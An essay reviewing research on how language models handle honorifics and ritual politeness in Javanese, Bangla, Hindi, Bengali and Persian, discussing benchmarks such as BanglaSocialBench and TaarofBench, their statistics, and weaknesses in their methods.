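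Young Javanese speakers' limited krama may be a reason to hold models to a higher standard. The Conversation's *Javanese millennials in Indonesia embrace local language varieties their way* reports that young Javanese with limited krama are still keen to learn it. They might well ask a chatbot to draft a wedding speech or a message to a future father-in-law. Because they could not check the wording themselves, a misplaced ngoko word such as *nganggo* might go unnoticed until the father-in-law read it. When a user asks for krama, the model should therefore get it right by the standards of people who speak it well.

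Tests of ngoko need to accept more variation than tests of krama, because ngoko differs more by region. Aji and colleagues list *ora* for "not" in western and central Java and *gak* in the east, while krama has *mboten* and varies little from place to place. A test with a single reference sentence would penalise a model for writing good eastern ngoko.

When the user hasn't specified a speech level, several answers may be acceptable, including one in Indonesian or a question about who will read the message. Only native speakers can judge which answers are acceptable, and neither Farhansyah and colleagues nor Prayoga and colleagues asked native speakers to rate the models' Javanese. Such raters would have to include older people as well as students, because krama is mostly addressed to older people.

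## Three words for "you" in Bangla

Bangla speakers convey much of their respect through the word for "you", while Javanese speakers use a large part of their vocabulary to do so. A Bangla speaker addressing one person has to choose among *apni*, *tumi* and *tui*. *Apni* is the respectful form for elders, superiors and strangers. *Tumi* is familiar and suits peers and many younger people. *Tui* is for close friends, siblings and children, though it can also mark someone as inferior.

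In *Representation of Social Class and Hierarchy in Bangla Address Terms*, Snigdha (2022) recorded a man called Farhad using all three words at a university in one day. He said *apni* and "sir" to a senior professor, who addressed him as *tumi* and by his first name. He and a colleague of his own age called each other *tumi*, and he and a friend called each other *tui*.

Leaving out the pronoun does not avoid the choice, because the verb changes too. *The delay in the acquisition of Bangla politeness* (Roy, 2024) gives the example of a married couple who work together and live in a large family. One asks the other, "Will you come to work tomorrow?"

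| Where they are | Sentence |
|---|---|
| At work, with colleagues | *Apni ki kalke kaaje ashben?* |
| At home, with family | *Tumi ki kalke kaaje ashbe?* |
| In private | *Tui ki kalke kaaje ashbi?* |

The couple's relationship is the same in all three, so a model also has to consider who else is present.

Pronoun choice also depends on social class. According to Snigdha, upper-class people say *tumi* or *tui* to working-class people of any age and receive *apni* in return, which is a modern example of Brown and Gilman's power rule.

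### Kinship terms as forms of address

Bangla speakers also address people by kinship terms, including people who are not relatives. Calling an older person by name is generally disrespectful, so a speaker might call a stranger *bhai* ("brother"), *apa* ("elder sister") or *chacha* ("uncle"), depending on the stranger's age and sex. Some of the terms differ between Muslim and Hindu families, as in these four examples from Snigdha's long list.

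| Relative | Muslim families | Hindu families |
|---|---|---|
| Father's sister | *fupu* | *pishi* |
| Mother's sister | *khala* | *mashi* |
| Mother's mother | *nani* | *didima* |
| Mother's brother | *mama* | *mama* |

A letter in which a Hindu man calls his father's sister *fupu* could be perfectly respectful and still be wrong.

### The test

The main test of models on these choices is *BanglaSocialBench*, which appeared in July 2026. Six native speakers, four Muslim and two Hindu, wrote its 1,719 items. All six were lifelong residents of Bangladesh. They could take ideas from novels, plays and ethnographies but had to write every scenario from scratch, which makes it less likely that a model saw the items in training.

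| Domain | Items | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Address terms: pronouns | 590 | Picks *apni*, *tumi* or *tui* |
| Address terms: kinship terms and titles | 392 | Picks one of four |
| Kinship reasoning | 345 | Works out how two people are related |
| Social customs | 392 | Picks the most fitting of four responses |

The kinship puzzles mostly test logic. In one, the model must work out how the daughter of the son of the father of Rashed's father's sister is related to Rashed. The customs items come closer to testing politeness. In one, a guest says "No, no, I won't eat anything", and Bangladeshi custom requires the host to insist. But some of the wrong options are absurd, such as telling a spouse that one's anger is eight out of ten, so a high score on the customs items is not very impressive.

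For the pronoun items, the writers varied the setting, the speakers' relative age and gender, the tone, and the purpose of the remark. In one item, a second-grade pupil politely asks his maths teacher to look at a problem. In another, an elderly aunt speaks affectionately to her young niece. The paper prints both items without their accepted answers, but by the rules above the pupil can only use *apni*, while the aunt could reasonably use either *tumi* or *tui*. Annotators could list a second acceptable pronoun, and either answer counts as correct.

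Two annotators labelled each item independently. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agreed, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each used each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Overall kappa was 0.82, but it was lower for the pronoun items. On the annotators' first choices, kappa for pronouns ranged from 0.64 in everyday social interaction to 0.79 in hospitals. It averaged 0.77 when the researchers also counted second choices.

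The annotators then discussed their disagreements, senior annotators checked the results, and the team dropped about 13 per cent of the drafts. The remaining items are therefore probably clearer than many real situations. They also follow the standard colloquial Bangla of Bangladesh, so a form that is normal in Sylhet or Chittagong could be marked as an error.

### Scores and chance

The researchers tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025, zero-shot and entirely in Bangla. A model that guessed at random would get a third of the pronoun items with one acceptable answer and two-thirds of those with two. There were 433 of the former and 157 of the latter:

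(433/590 × 1/3) + (157/590 × 2/3) = 42.2%

The paper's headline scores for address terms range from 46 to 81 per cent. The baseline for these scores is about 35 per cent, not 42.2 per cent, because they also include the 392 items on kinship terms and titles, where guessing gets only a quarter right. The last two columns below separate the two sets, using the paper's overall scores and the expected error counts in its statistical tables.

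| Model | All address terms | Pronouns | Kinship terms and titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.2% | 85.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 83.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.2% | 81.7% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.5% | 76.8% | 73.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.4% | 85.6% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.0% | 73.1% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.8% | 72.9% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.8% | 68.6% | 58.9% |
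| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.2% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61.9% | 76.6% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 66.3% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2% | 60.5% | 24.7% |
| Random guessing | 35.3% | 42.2% | 25.0% |

The combined score hides differences between performance on pronouns and on the other items. Gemma 3 27B got one more pronoun item right than Gemini 2.5 Flash but was almost 20 points behind on kinship terms and titles. Llama 3 8B was well above chance on pronouns but no better than chance on the rest. Even the best models chose an unacceptable pronoun about one time in seven, although the scenarios stated who was speaking to whom.

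Larger models did better within the same family. Gemma 3's 12-billion-parameter version scored 66 per cent on pronouns, and its 27-billion-parameter version scored 86 per cent. Newer models may well do better, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the test on 2026 models. *BaSCo*, another Bangla benchmark that covers age and hierarchy, tests social bias and cultural reasoning instead.

### Too much respect

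When models chose the wrong pronoun, it was much more often too polite than not polite enough, the reverse of the lean towards ngoko in written Javanese. The errors were concentrated in scenes where an elder addressed someone younger, such as a mother angrily asking her teenage son about his studies, and in informal settings. Models did better when a younger person addressed an elder, and in offices and schools.

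To check that this pattern was not luck, the researchers used Pearson's chi-squared test. GPT-4o, for instance, made 99 errors on the 590 pronoun items, or 16.8 per cent. If age made no difference, every age group would have about that error rate, and the smallest group, with 188 items, would contain about 32 errors. The test compares each observed count O with the expected count E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

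A large total means that the errors are unevenly spread. GPT-4o's total for age was 26.6, and a total that large would occur by chance about twice in a million. To find which groups were responsible, the researchers calculated a standardised residual for each, (O − E)/√E, and treated values above 2 or below −2 as notable.

Age and setting had a statistically significant effect on all twelve models, while the speakers' gender had no significant effect on any. Tone had a significant effect on DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B, and the purpose of the remark only on Llama 3.3 70B. That last result is weak evidence, since the researchers ran 60 such tests and about three would cross the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The age effect was weakest in Llama 3 8B, the least accurate model. Its errors were spread more evenly, as they would be if it were often guessing.

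These tests establish that the pattern is real, but the lean towards *apni* and the concentration of errors may be a single finding. A model cannot be too polite when a pupil should say *apni* to a teacher, because no pronoun ranks above *apni*, but it can be too polite when a mother should say *tumi* or *tui* to her son. A model that fell back on *apni* whenever it was unsure would therefore do well with elders and badly with children, even if it understood both relationships equally well. The balance between over- and under-politeness also depends on how many items allow each kind of error. Reporting error rates separately for items where the correct pronoun is *apni*, *tumi* or *tui* would show how strong the lean is.

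Annotator disagreement explains only part of the pattern. Agreement was lowest in everyday social interaction, where models also did badly, but it was nearly as low in offices, where they did well.

Over-politeness here also means more respect than convention requires, which is not always more than people deserve. In one item, a teenage boy tells an elderly cobbler to clean his shoes. The cobbler's age calls for *apni*, but the class custom Snigdha describes allows *tumi*. The annotators had to record what Bangladeshis generally do, which is a sensible rule for a test. But if a model is wrong to pick *apni* for the cobbler, that is a different kind of mistake from having a mother say *apni* to her son.

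### Certainty where two answers are right

For six of the models, the researchers could also see how likely each answer was. Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researchers labelled the pronouns A, B and C, took the log-probability ℓ of each letter among the model's five likeliest continuations, and rescaled the results so that the options added up to 1:

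P(c) = exp(ℓ_c) / Σ exp(ℓ_c′)

They then recorded the highest of the three probabilities for each item. When it is above 0.67, one pronoun is more than twice as likely as any other.

On the 157 items with two acceptable pronouns, the median of this highest probability was 1.00 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek V3.1, so each model put almost all its probability on one pronoun in at least half of these items. The median was just as high on the items with one acceptable answer. Only Llama 3 8B had a lower median, at 0.54.

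The paper treats this as poor calibration and argues that a model should be less certain when two answers are right. That is doubtful, because the prompt asks how one person would conventionally address another and allows only a single letter as the answer. An aunt also has to pick one pronoun, and may have called her niece *tumi* for years without considering *tui*. The annotators' second choices show that another form is acceptable, but not how often people use it. If nineteen aunts in twenty say *tumi*, a model that strongly favours *tumi* describes them well. The scoring also gives no reason to hedge, since both pronouns earn full marks.

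Switching between forms that are each acceptable can be a fault. Shuvo, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found models mixing *apni* and *tumi* within a single Bangla document in *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice*.

The experiment does not establish the abstract's further claim that models fail to recognise that several pronouns can be acceptable, because nobody asked the models which pronouns were acceptable. A model could put all its probability on *tumi* and still answer correctly if a user asked whether *tui* would also be fine. A wrong answer to that question would show a gap in the model's knowledge that could mislead a learner.

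Certainty about wrong answers would be more worrying. DeepSeek V3.1 got 31 per cent of the pronoun items wrong, but the medians don't show whether it was as sure of those as of the rest, because the errors might all be in the less certain half of its answers.

### Muslim terms in Hindu families

The researchers found a different bias in the kinship terms when they looked for cases where a model used a term from the wrong religious community. They signalled religion either directly ("a Muslim person") or through a name, such as Rahat for a Muslim and Arnab Roy for a Hindu. For example, a model had to choose whether Arnab Roy would call his father's sister *pishi*, *mashi*, *khala* or *fupu*. The researchers also asked the same questions without giving options.

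Most of the errors went one way, with Muslim terms replacing Hindu ones.

| Model | Muslim term for a Hindu speaker | Hindu term for a Muslim speaker |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 14 |

The columns follow the paper's main text. The caption of the paper's table gives the opposite direction, but this must be a mistake, because the main text repeatedly describes the skew as towards Muslim terms.

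The skew was statistically significant in eleven of the twelve models, all except Gemma 3 12B. But each model made only 24 to 65 errors, and these are less independent than the test assumes because the researchers pooled answers to the same questions with and without options. One gap in a model's vocabulary, such as *pishi*, could therefore be counted as several errors. A split of 51 to 5 is still convincing, but Qwen's 38 to 21 is much less so.

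GPT-4o, one of the models being tested, first flagged possible errors. Native speakers then checked every case it flagged, which removes false alarms but cannot catch errors GPT-4o missed.

One likely reason for the skew is that most Bangladeshis are Muslim and every prompt told the model to answer according to Bangladeshi culture. A model may have given more weight to the country than to the name Arnab Roy. Repeating the questions with Bangladesh replaced by the Indian state of West Bengal, where most Bangla speakers are Hindu, would show whether the bias depends on the place named in the prompt or whether models are better at using the Muslim terms.

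### Formal text or caution?

The researchers suggest that models often rely on "safe, default heuristics" instead of reasoning about the relationship, but this does not explain why *apni* became the default. One possible cause is the training text, since official letters and public notices address people formally, while a mother's scolding of her son is rarely written down. The Javanese results fit this explanation, because written Javanese is mostly casual and models writing it were too casual. In both languages, models seem to default to the register that is common in writing.

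Alternatively, companies may train models to be cautious, and *apni* is the cautious choice. A rude chatbot is likely to draw more complaints than a stiff one, so raters in preference tuning may reward formality. *Personal Pronouns–Nominative Case* (Dey and Ranjan, 2026), a chapter of a Bangla textbook, similarly tells beginners to avoid *tui* because using it wrongly may upset people. Models' general behaviour gives this view some support. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that they rely too much on politeness that avoids imposing, even where people prefer to build rapport.

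Caution could still explain the Bangla errors even though it didn't show up in Javanese. A cautious model would have given the grandchild krama alus, but that requires dozens of special words that a model may not know, whereas *apni* and its verb endings are easy to produce. The textbook's advice explains only some of the errors. A learner who followed it would call a child *tumi*, so it accounts for models using *tui* too rarely but not for their using *apni* in place of *tumi*.

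The study tested only the finished models, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Testing the untuned versions of open models such as Llama 3 8B on the pronoun items would show whether they also overuse *apni*.

The design of the questions may also have contributed. *Apni* is option A in the prompt template and in every example the paper prints, and language models sometimes favour an option because of its position. A model that picked A when uncertain would seem too polite and would do worst with children and friends, as these models did. The wording may also favour *apni*, since some of the office and hospital questions use an honorific verb for the speaker, which could make *apni* seem the natural choice for the listener too. Shuffling the options and rewording those questions would be easy, and researchers should try both before explaining the pattern by how the models were trained.

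## Who receives honorifics in Hindi and Bengali text

The choice among *apni*, *tumi* and *tui* depends on whom the speaker is addressing. Speakers of Hindi and Bengali (Bangla) must also choose a form when referring to a third person, such as the subject of an encyclopaedia article.

| Language | Plain | Honorific | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | *Ravi aaya hai*: Ravi / come (singular) / is | *Ravi aaye hain*: Ravi / come (plural) / are | "Ravi has come" |
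| Bengali | *Shey likheche*: he or she (plain) / has written (plain) | *Tini likhechen*: he or she (respectful) / has written (respectful) | "He/she has written" |

The two Hindi sentences come from Bhalla and Alok's *Re-visiting honorification in Hindi and the discourse particle jii*. Both refer to one person, Ravi, but Hindi uses the plural to show respect, so the verb alone shows whether the speaker is being respectful towards him. Bengali has a separate respectful pronoun and a matching verb ending.

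Repeating the name instead of using a pronoun doesn't avoid the choice, because the verb still has to take either the plain or the respectful form. Hindi has a partial exception in many past-tense sentences, where the subject takes the marker *ne* and the verb does not agree with it. But the writer must still choose between plain *usne* and respectful *unhone* for the next "he" or "she". A biography also usually opens by stating what its subject is or was, which in the past tense requires a choice between *tha* ("was") and *the* ("were").

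### Ten thousand biographies in each language

In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied how Wikipedia's editors make this choice, for which the site gives no clear rules. They sampled just over 10,000 articles in each language, nearly all about people and the rest about gods, animals and fictional characters. They had also considered Japanese and Korean, but dropped both after a preliminary look at 100 articles in each found mostly neutral forms.

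GPT-4o, a 2024 model, labelled the pronouns and verbs in the first paragraph of each article as honorific or not. It also recorded eight facts about the article's subject, including gender, age group, reputation and whether the person came from the culture of the article's language. Two native speakers per language then labelled 100 articles independently. They agreed with each other on the honorifics in 99 per cent of the Hindi articles and 98 per cent of the Bengali ones. GPT-4o agreed with them in about 93 per cent of the Hindi articles (kappa 0.78) and 85 per cent of the Bengali ones (kappa 0.47).

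GPT-4o's labels are reported to be reliable. That seems fair for Hindi, but the Bengali labels are much weaker than 85 per cent agreement suggests. The agreement figures imply that the native speakers found honorifics in about 90 of the 100 Bengali articles, so a program that answered "honorific" every time would have agreed with them more often than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o rarely reported an honorific where there was none, but it missed about 15 per cent of the real ones. The same figures imply that at least half of the Bengali articles it labelled non-honorific were honorific, compared with about a fifth in Hindi.

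The instructions may have caused some of these errors. The Bengali pronouns *tãra* and *tara* differ in writing only by a mark for a nasal vowel. The human annotators' guidelines stated that writers use the two interchangeably, while GPT-4o's prompt listed *tara* only as a plain form.

### Men, elders and villains

Honorifics appeared in 77.9 per cent of the Hindi articles and 86.6 per cent of the Bengali ones. One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but its table of counts and its results by gender support the order given here. The true difference is probably larger, since GPT-4o missed so many Bengali honorifics. The shares below for men, women and older people are calculated from the paper's ratios.

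| Subject of the article | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78% | 87% |
| Men | 82% | 88% |
| Women | 68% | 85% |
| People over 60 | 87% | 94% |

If Hindi Wikipedia used honorifics for women as often as it does for men, about 410 more of the 2,941 articles on women would have them. The Bengali gap is only about 3.5 percentage points, and so many of GPT-4o's labels are wrong that it's hard to say whether the gap is real. Random errors would make a real gap look smaller, but GPT-4o could have created a false one if it missed honorifics more often in articles about women.

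Famous subjects might also be older or more often male, so Mukherjee and colleagues used logistic regression to separate the effects. If p is the probability that an article uses honorifics, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + …

where b₀ is a constant and each of the other terms is the coefficient for one attribute of the subject. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds. For men in Hindi the odds are about 4.5, because 4.5 articles use honorifics for each one that doesn't. Taking the exponential of the difference between two coefficients shows how many times higher the odds are for one group than for the other, with the remaining attributes held fixed.

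| Comparison | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Famous against infamous | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| Over 60 against under 18 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| Men against women | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Own culture against foreign ("exotic") | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Without any adjustment, the odds of receiving an honorific in Hindi are also about 2.1 times as high for men as for women, so differences in age, fame and the other recorded attributes explain almost none of the gap. Profession, which the study did not record, might explain some of it. If Hindi editors use honorifics more for politicians than for film actors, and a larger share of the women are actors, a gap would appear even if editors treated men and women in the same job alike.

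Infamy has the largest effect in Hindi, though the evidence is limited. R. E. Dyer, the officer responsible for the Jallianwala Bagh massacre of 1919, gets plain forms in both languages. But GPT-4o labelled only 83 Hindi subjects and 130 Bengali ones as infamous, and it judged reputation from the same paragraph as the honorifics, so the lack of honorifics may have made it more likely to label a subject infamous. The age comparison has even fewer cases, with 66 Hindi subjects and 65 Bengali ones under 18.

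Two of the paper's examples of gender bias are also weak. Rubina Ali and Malala Yousafzai receive honorifics in Bengali and plain forms in Hindi, but both became famous as children, and Hindi editors may have kept the forms they first used for them. The 14-point gap across thousands of articles is better evidence than either example.

The lower rate for foreigners may be due to translation rather than prejudice. Articles on foreigners may more often be translated from English, where "he was" does not mark respect, so a translator can easily use the singular by mistake. Comparing translated articles with original ones would test this.

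### What six language models did

The final version of the study, from November 2025, also had six language models write about 1,000 culturally balanced entities and translate text about them. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the models used honorifics differently from Wikipedia. The models' preferences varied with the task, the language and the attributes of the person described, so they can't be summarized as a single preference like the one for *apni* in the Bangla pronoun test.

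A model can differ from Wikipedia without being wrong. Few people would want to correct a model that used honorifics equally for women and men in Hindi text, although Wikipedia does not. Overall rates are also hard to compare, because foreigners make up only 38 per cent of the Hindi Wikipedia sample. A model that copied Wikipedia's habits exactly would use honorifics less often on a list with more foreigners.

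For someone as famous as Subhas Chandra Bose, a model may also be repeating the forms used for him in its training data. Replacing his name in the biography with a made-up name of the same gender and community would show whether the model was responding to his name or to the facts of his life.

Inability to handle the grammar probably doesn't explain the departures, at least in large models. *UrBLiMP* (Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues, 2025) tested honorific agreement in Urdu, which is closely related to Hindi and forms it in the same way. Each test paired a sentence such as *behan ji mujh se naraz thin* ("Sister was upset with me"), which has the plural verb that the respectful *ji* requires, with a version that has the singular *thi*. A model was right if it assigned the correct version a higher probability. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 99 per cent and Llama 3 70B 98 per cent, compared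 with 94 per cent for native speakers, but Gemma 3 27B scored only about 84 per cent.

In these sentences, *ji* already marks respect for the sister, so the model only has to use the matching verb form. A biography of an actress contains no such marker, so the writer has to decide whether to use honorifics.

The Urdu test also compares six models before and after instruction tuning, with mixed results. Gemma 3's smallest version fell from 73 to 56 per cent and its 12-billion-parameter version from 85 to 80, while both Granite models rose by about five points. The other two Gemma models hardly changed. Judging by the percentages, the test has only 153 sentence pairs, so a five-point change is about eight pairs. The results give no sign that tuning generally damages honorific agreement, though a model could keep producing the right verb forms and still change which people it uses them for.

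Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the six-model test on 2026 models.

### What native speakers prefer

Mukherjee and colleagues also asked their native speakers which form they would use for 100 of the subjects in an online article for a general audience. The Hindi speakers chose honorifics 81 per cent of the time and the Bengali speakers 91 per cent, both slightly more often than Wikipedia. The Hindi speakers treated men and women almost alike, with coefficients of 0.12 and 0.09, compared with 0.57 and −0.15 for Wikipedia.

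The paper concludes that Hindi Wikipedia differs from native speakers in how gender affects the use of honorifics, but agrees with them on the effect of fame. The first conclusion is plausible but has little evidence behind it. A random hundred articles would include about 27 women, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points on the gap in honorific use between women and men, more than Wikipedia's entire gap. The second conclusion has almost no support, because fewer than one Hindi subject in a hundred was infamous, and the speakers' apparent refusal to use honorifics for such people may reflect their view of a single villain.

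Two people also can't represent several hundred million. They agreed almost perfectly on which form an article used, but that mostly requires reading the verb. Deciding which form someone *should* get is harder, and an overall rate of 81 per cent could hide disagreement between speakers about whom to honour. Bhalla and Alok report that speakers disagree even about grammar. *Devi-ji ghar pe hai* ("The lady is at home") combines the respectful *ji* with a singular verb. Speakers of western Hindi reject it, while eastern speakers partly accept it in the right context. Bhalla and Alok come from different sides of this divide and disagree about a similar sentence themselves. Roy, in *On the context layer of Bangla pronouns*, finds that formality in Bengali also varies between speakers and changes from one generation to the next.

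### When usage itself is unequal

The easiest way to choose a test's correct answers is to use what people write. *BanglaSocialBench* took a similar approach by having annotators record what Bangladeshis generally do, even in scenes where the answer depended on class. The same approach applied to Hindi biographies would reward a model for using honorifics for men more often than for women.

The case for following usage is that speakers decide how to show respect, and a model company has no business reforming their grammar. A writer may choose a plain form deliberately. Bhalla and Alok describe a police officer who says *us masterni-ji ko andar bhejo* ("Send that teacher inside") about a teacher suspected of a crime. The *ji* gives her the respect due to teachers, and the plain *us* ("that") takes some of it away. A model that "corrected" *us* to the respectful *un* would remove that meaning.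 Similarly, a Hindi writer who refuses General Dyer an honorific is probably commenting on the Amritsar massacre.

Hundreds of editors seem much less likely to intend a statement about women. The gender gap looks more like an unintended habit, and the small survey offers limited support for this. A model that learns the habit will also spread it, since it may write far more biographies than any editor.

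There is a good case for applying different standards to different attributes. A test could accept either form for villains, but it should check for consistency across genders by changing only the gender in a biography and counting how often the honorific changes. Nobody would have to decide how much respect an actor deserves. A model could pass by using honorifics for everybody, including Dyer, so this test would have to be paired with others where the plain form is right, such as a story about a child playing.

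Hindi has no neutral verb form, but Wikipedia's editors could still agree on a uniform rule, such as using honorifics for every adult. Mukherjee and colleagues call for guidelines in each language. A uniform rule would also give models more consistent text to learn from.

### Are Hindi and Bengali low-resource?

Hindi and Bengali are among the largest languages in the world by number of speakers, with about 345 million and 237 million native speakers respectively. Researchers still often call them low-resource. *Paramanu* (2024) uses the term for a group of Indian languages that includes both, and Das, Ahmed and Guha (2025), in *Auditing Political Bias in Text Generation by GPT-4*, use it for Bengali. The label is fair compared with English, but "medium-resource" would be more accurate. Both languages have far more resources than most, including tens of thousands of Wikipedia articles about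 individuals (28,755 in Hindi and 51,293 in Bengali).

For smaller languages, the case is mainly a warning about method. GPT-4o mislabelled 15 per cent of the articles in Bengali, so researchers should not trust a model to annotate honorifics in a language with far less text unless people check more than 100 articles. Unequal use of honorifics may also matter more in these languages, because a small Wikipedia can make up a large share of a model's training text in the language.

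The specific findings will not carry over so easily, because even neighbouring languages mark respect in different places. Assamese has three levels of pronoun, but Ali notes in *Honorificity and Number Features are Distinct Processes* that its verbs mark respect only in the second person, so a test built on verbs like those in the Ravi sentences would detect no marking of respect. Kumari and Chandra (2026) report in *Honorificity feature as an enabler* that in the Darbhanga variety of Maithili, a third-person subject triggers verb agreement only if it is honorific.

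Magahi, another neighbour of Hindi, has a more demanding system than Hindi because its verbs reflect the speaker's respect for both the subject and the listener. In Bhalla and Alok's example "The teachers are coming", the verb *hathun* honours the teachers but not the listener, and *hau* honours neither. A model writing Magahi would have to make both judgements for a single verb, much as a Javanese speaker does when telling someone about Srini's lunch.

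## Ritual politeness in Persian

Hindi and Bengali writers show respect through their choice of word forms, but in Persian the harder decision is often whether to say yes or no. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Iranian taxi driver who ends a ride by telling the passenger, "Be my guest this time." He expects her to refuse the free ride and insist on paying until he takes the money. If she thanks him warmly and gets out, she is courteous by English standards but hasn't paid the fare he expected.

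This is taarof, a ritual in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, turn down things they want, and play down compliments. Iranians don't usually find the taxi case confusing. "Of course you know he doesn't mean it," a young woman from Tehran told IranWire.

Koutlaki (2002), in *Offers and expressions of thanks as face enhancing acts*, transcribes a longer example from the Tehran bazaar. A shopkeeper refuses payment eight times, once swearing to God that he means it, while he adds up the bill with a discount. He also uses the set phrase *qabeli nadare* ("it's not worthy of you"). The customers keep thanking him, which means "no, we'll pay". As with soft refusals in Hindi, a listener can't tell what the speaker means from the words alone.

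Brown and Levinson's theory treats an offer as a threat to the hearer's face, because accepting it creates a debt. Koutlaki argues that Persian offers and refusals instead raise the standing of both people. A shopkeeper who makes such an offer shows that he is generous and presents the customer as someone who deserves generosity.

The number of rounds of offer and refusal varies. The Los Angeles Times' *In the Persian world of 'ta'arof'* (2015) describes a guest who accepts a drink on the third offer, while Koutlaki found that people refuse at least once and often more. One of Koutlaki's informants said that some guests leave the table half-hungry because the host did not insist enough.

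Taarof can also be out of place. If an employee brings a special tea from home and offers it to the chief executive, ritually refusing it would be a snub. CARLA's *Invitations*, a guide for language teachers, says that an invitation naming a day and time is more likely to be genuine than a vague one, but Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Taʿārof* warns that sincere and insincere offers are often hard to tell apart.

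### Why Persian is a useful case

Persian has more data than most languages that researchers call low-resource. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) lists Persian tests of language understanding, inference, medicine and school subjects, and developers have adapted several models to the language. Tests of Persian manners are newer and fewer, and there was no benchmark for taarof until 2025.

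The case matters because taarof scenarios test whether the model responds in a socially appropriate way, and an inappropriate response may contain no wrong words. It also matters because the researchers gave the same task to people who knew Iranian customs well, partly or hardly at all. None of the Javanese, Bangla or Hindi tests did this.

Persian has honorific word forms. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, a speaker replaces the plain verb *dadan* ("give") with *taqdim kardan* ("offer") for a gift to someone respected, and with *lotf kardan* ("do a favour") for a gift from that person. The main taarof test can't measure how models use these forms because its standard version is in English.

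### How TaarofBench works

Sadr and colleagues built TaarofBench from 450 role-play scenarios and described each one by six elements:

I = {E, Rᵤ, Rₘ, C, U, A}

| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E | Environment | An office in Iran |
| Rᵤ | The user's role | Boss |
| Rₘ | The model's role | Employee |
| C | Context | The boss gets up to pour some coffee |
| U | What the user says | "Do you want some coffee?" |
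| A | Expected reply | Decline at first, then accept |

The test is zero-shot. The model sees everything except A and writes the next line of the conversation.

The researchers identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural sources and wrote 150 scenarios by hand. (Their main text gives 100, but the appendix gives 150, and only 150 fits the total number of scenarios.) GPT-4 then wrote two variants of each, changing details such as the place and the roles but keeping the expected reply. Five native speakers with backgrounds in linguistics, language technology or social science reviewed all the scenarios. Taarof is expected in about 70 per cent of them and out of place in the rest.

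*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* is right that taarof is only a small part of Persian culture, but a narrow test makes the errors easier to interpret. A more serious limitation of TaarofBench is that the model writes only one line, so the benchmark tests single turns and not whole exchanges. A model that would refuse the coffee however often the boss offered it would still get full marks.

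Some of the expected replies are also debatable. In one scenario, a boss proposes a sushi dinner to an employee who is allergic to seafood. The employee is expected not to mention dietary needs at first, but many Iranians might mention the allergy.

GPT-4 used the scenario and the expected behaviour to grade each reply as meeting the expectation or not. The researchers labelled 50 replies and agreed with GPT-4 on 94 per cent. That is good evidence that GPT-4 could apply the expectations, but it doesn't show that the expectations were right.

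### Models and people

Sadr and colleagues tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, which is Llama 3 8B trained further on Persian text. They also had 33 people each answer 30 of the scenarios. Heritage speakers have a family connection to the language but mostly grew up elsewhere.

| Group | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
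| 11 native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 11 heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| 11 non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who did not know the custom. Their scores in the last column are weak evidence of how well they understand taarof, because anyone who takes every offer at face value will correctly accept the employee's tea.

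Ordinary politeness alone can also earn a score well above zero in the middle column, because it sometimes matches taarof, for instance when someone modestly plays down a compliment. Removing the words "in Iran" from the scenarios left the scores of the three larger models about the same, so much of their 34 to 42 per cent may have come from general politeness. Llama 3's score fell by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5, so these two had made some use of the mention of Iran.

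Native speakers missed the expected reply in almost one case in five. With only 11 speakers, it's hard to say how far this reflects changing customs, individual taste or overly strict expectations. But these factors are not enough to explain the gap of at least 40 points between the speakers and the models.

The non-Iranians' answers show how taarof can fail in the other direction. In one scenario, a host who has offered chocolate several times says, "I won't take no for an answer." The guest should accept a piece by then, but one participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" Ghaderi (2025) similarly notes in *How Ta'ārof works* that Westerners may take ritual insistence for dishonesty.

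### The same scenarios in Persian

The models did much better when Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian. In scenarios that call for taarof, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent. Scores rose by 33.1 points for GPT-4o, 25.2 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 12.8 for Llama 3 and 11.0 for Dorna.

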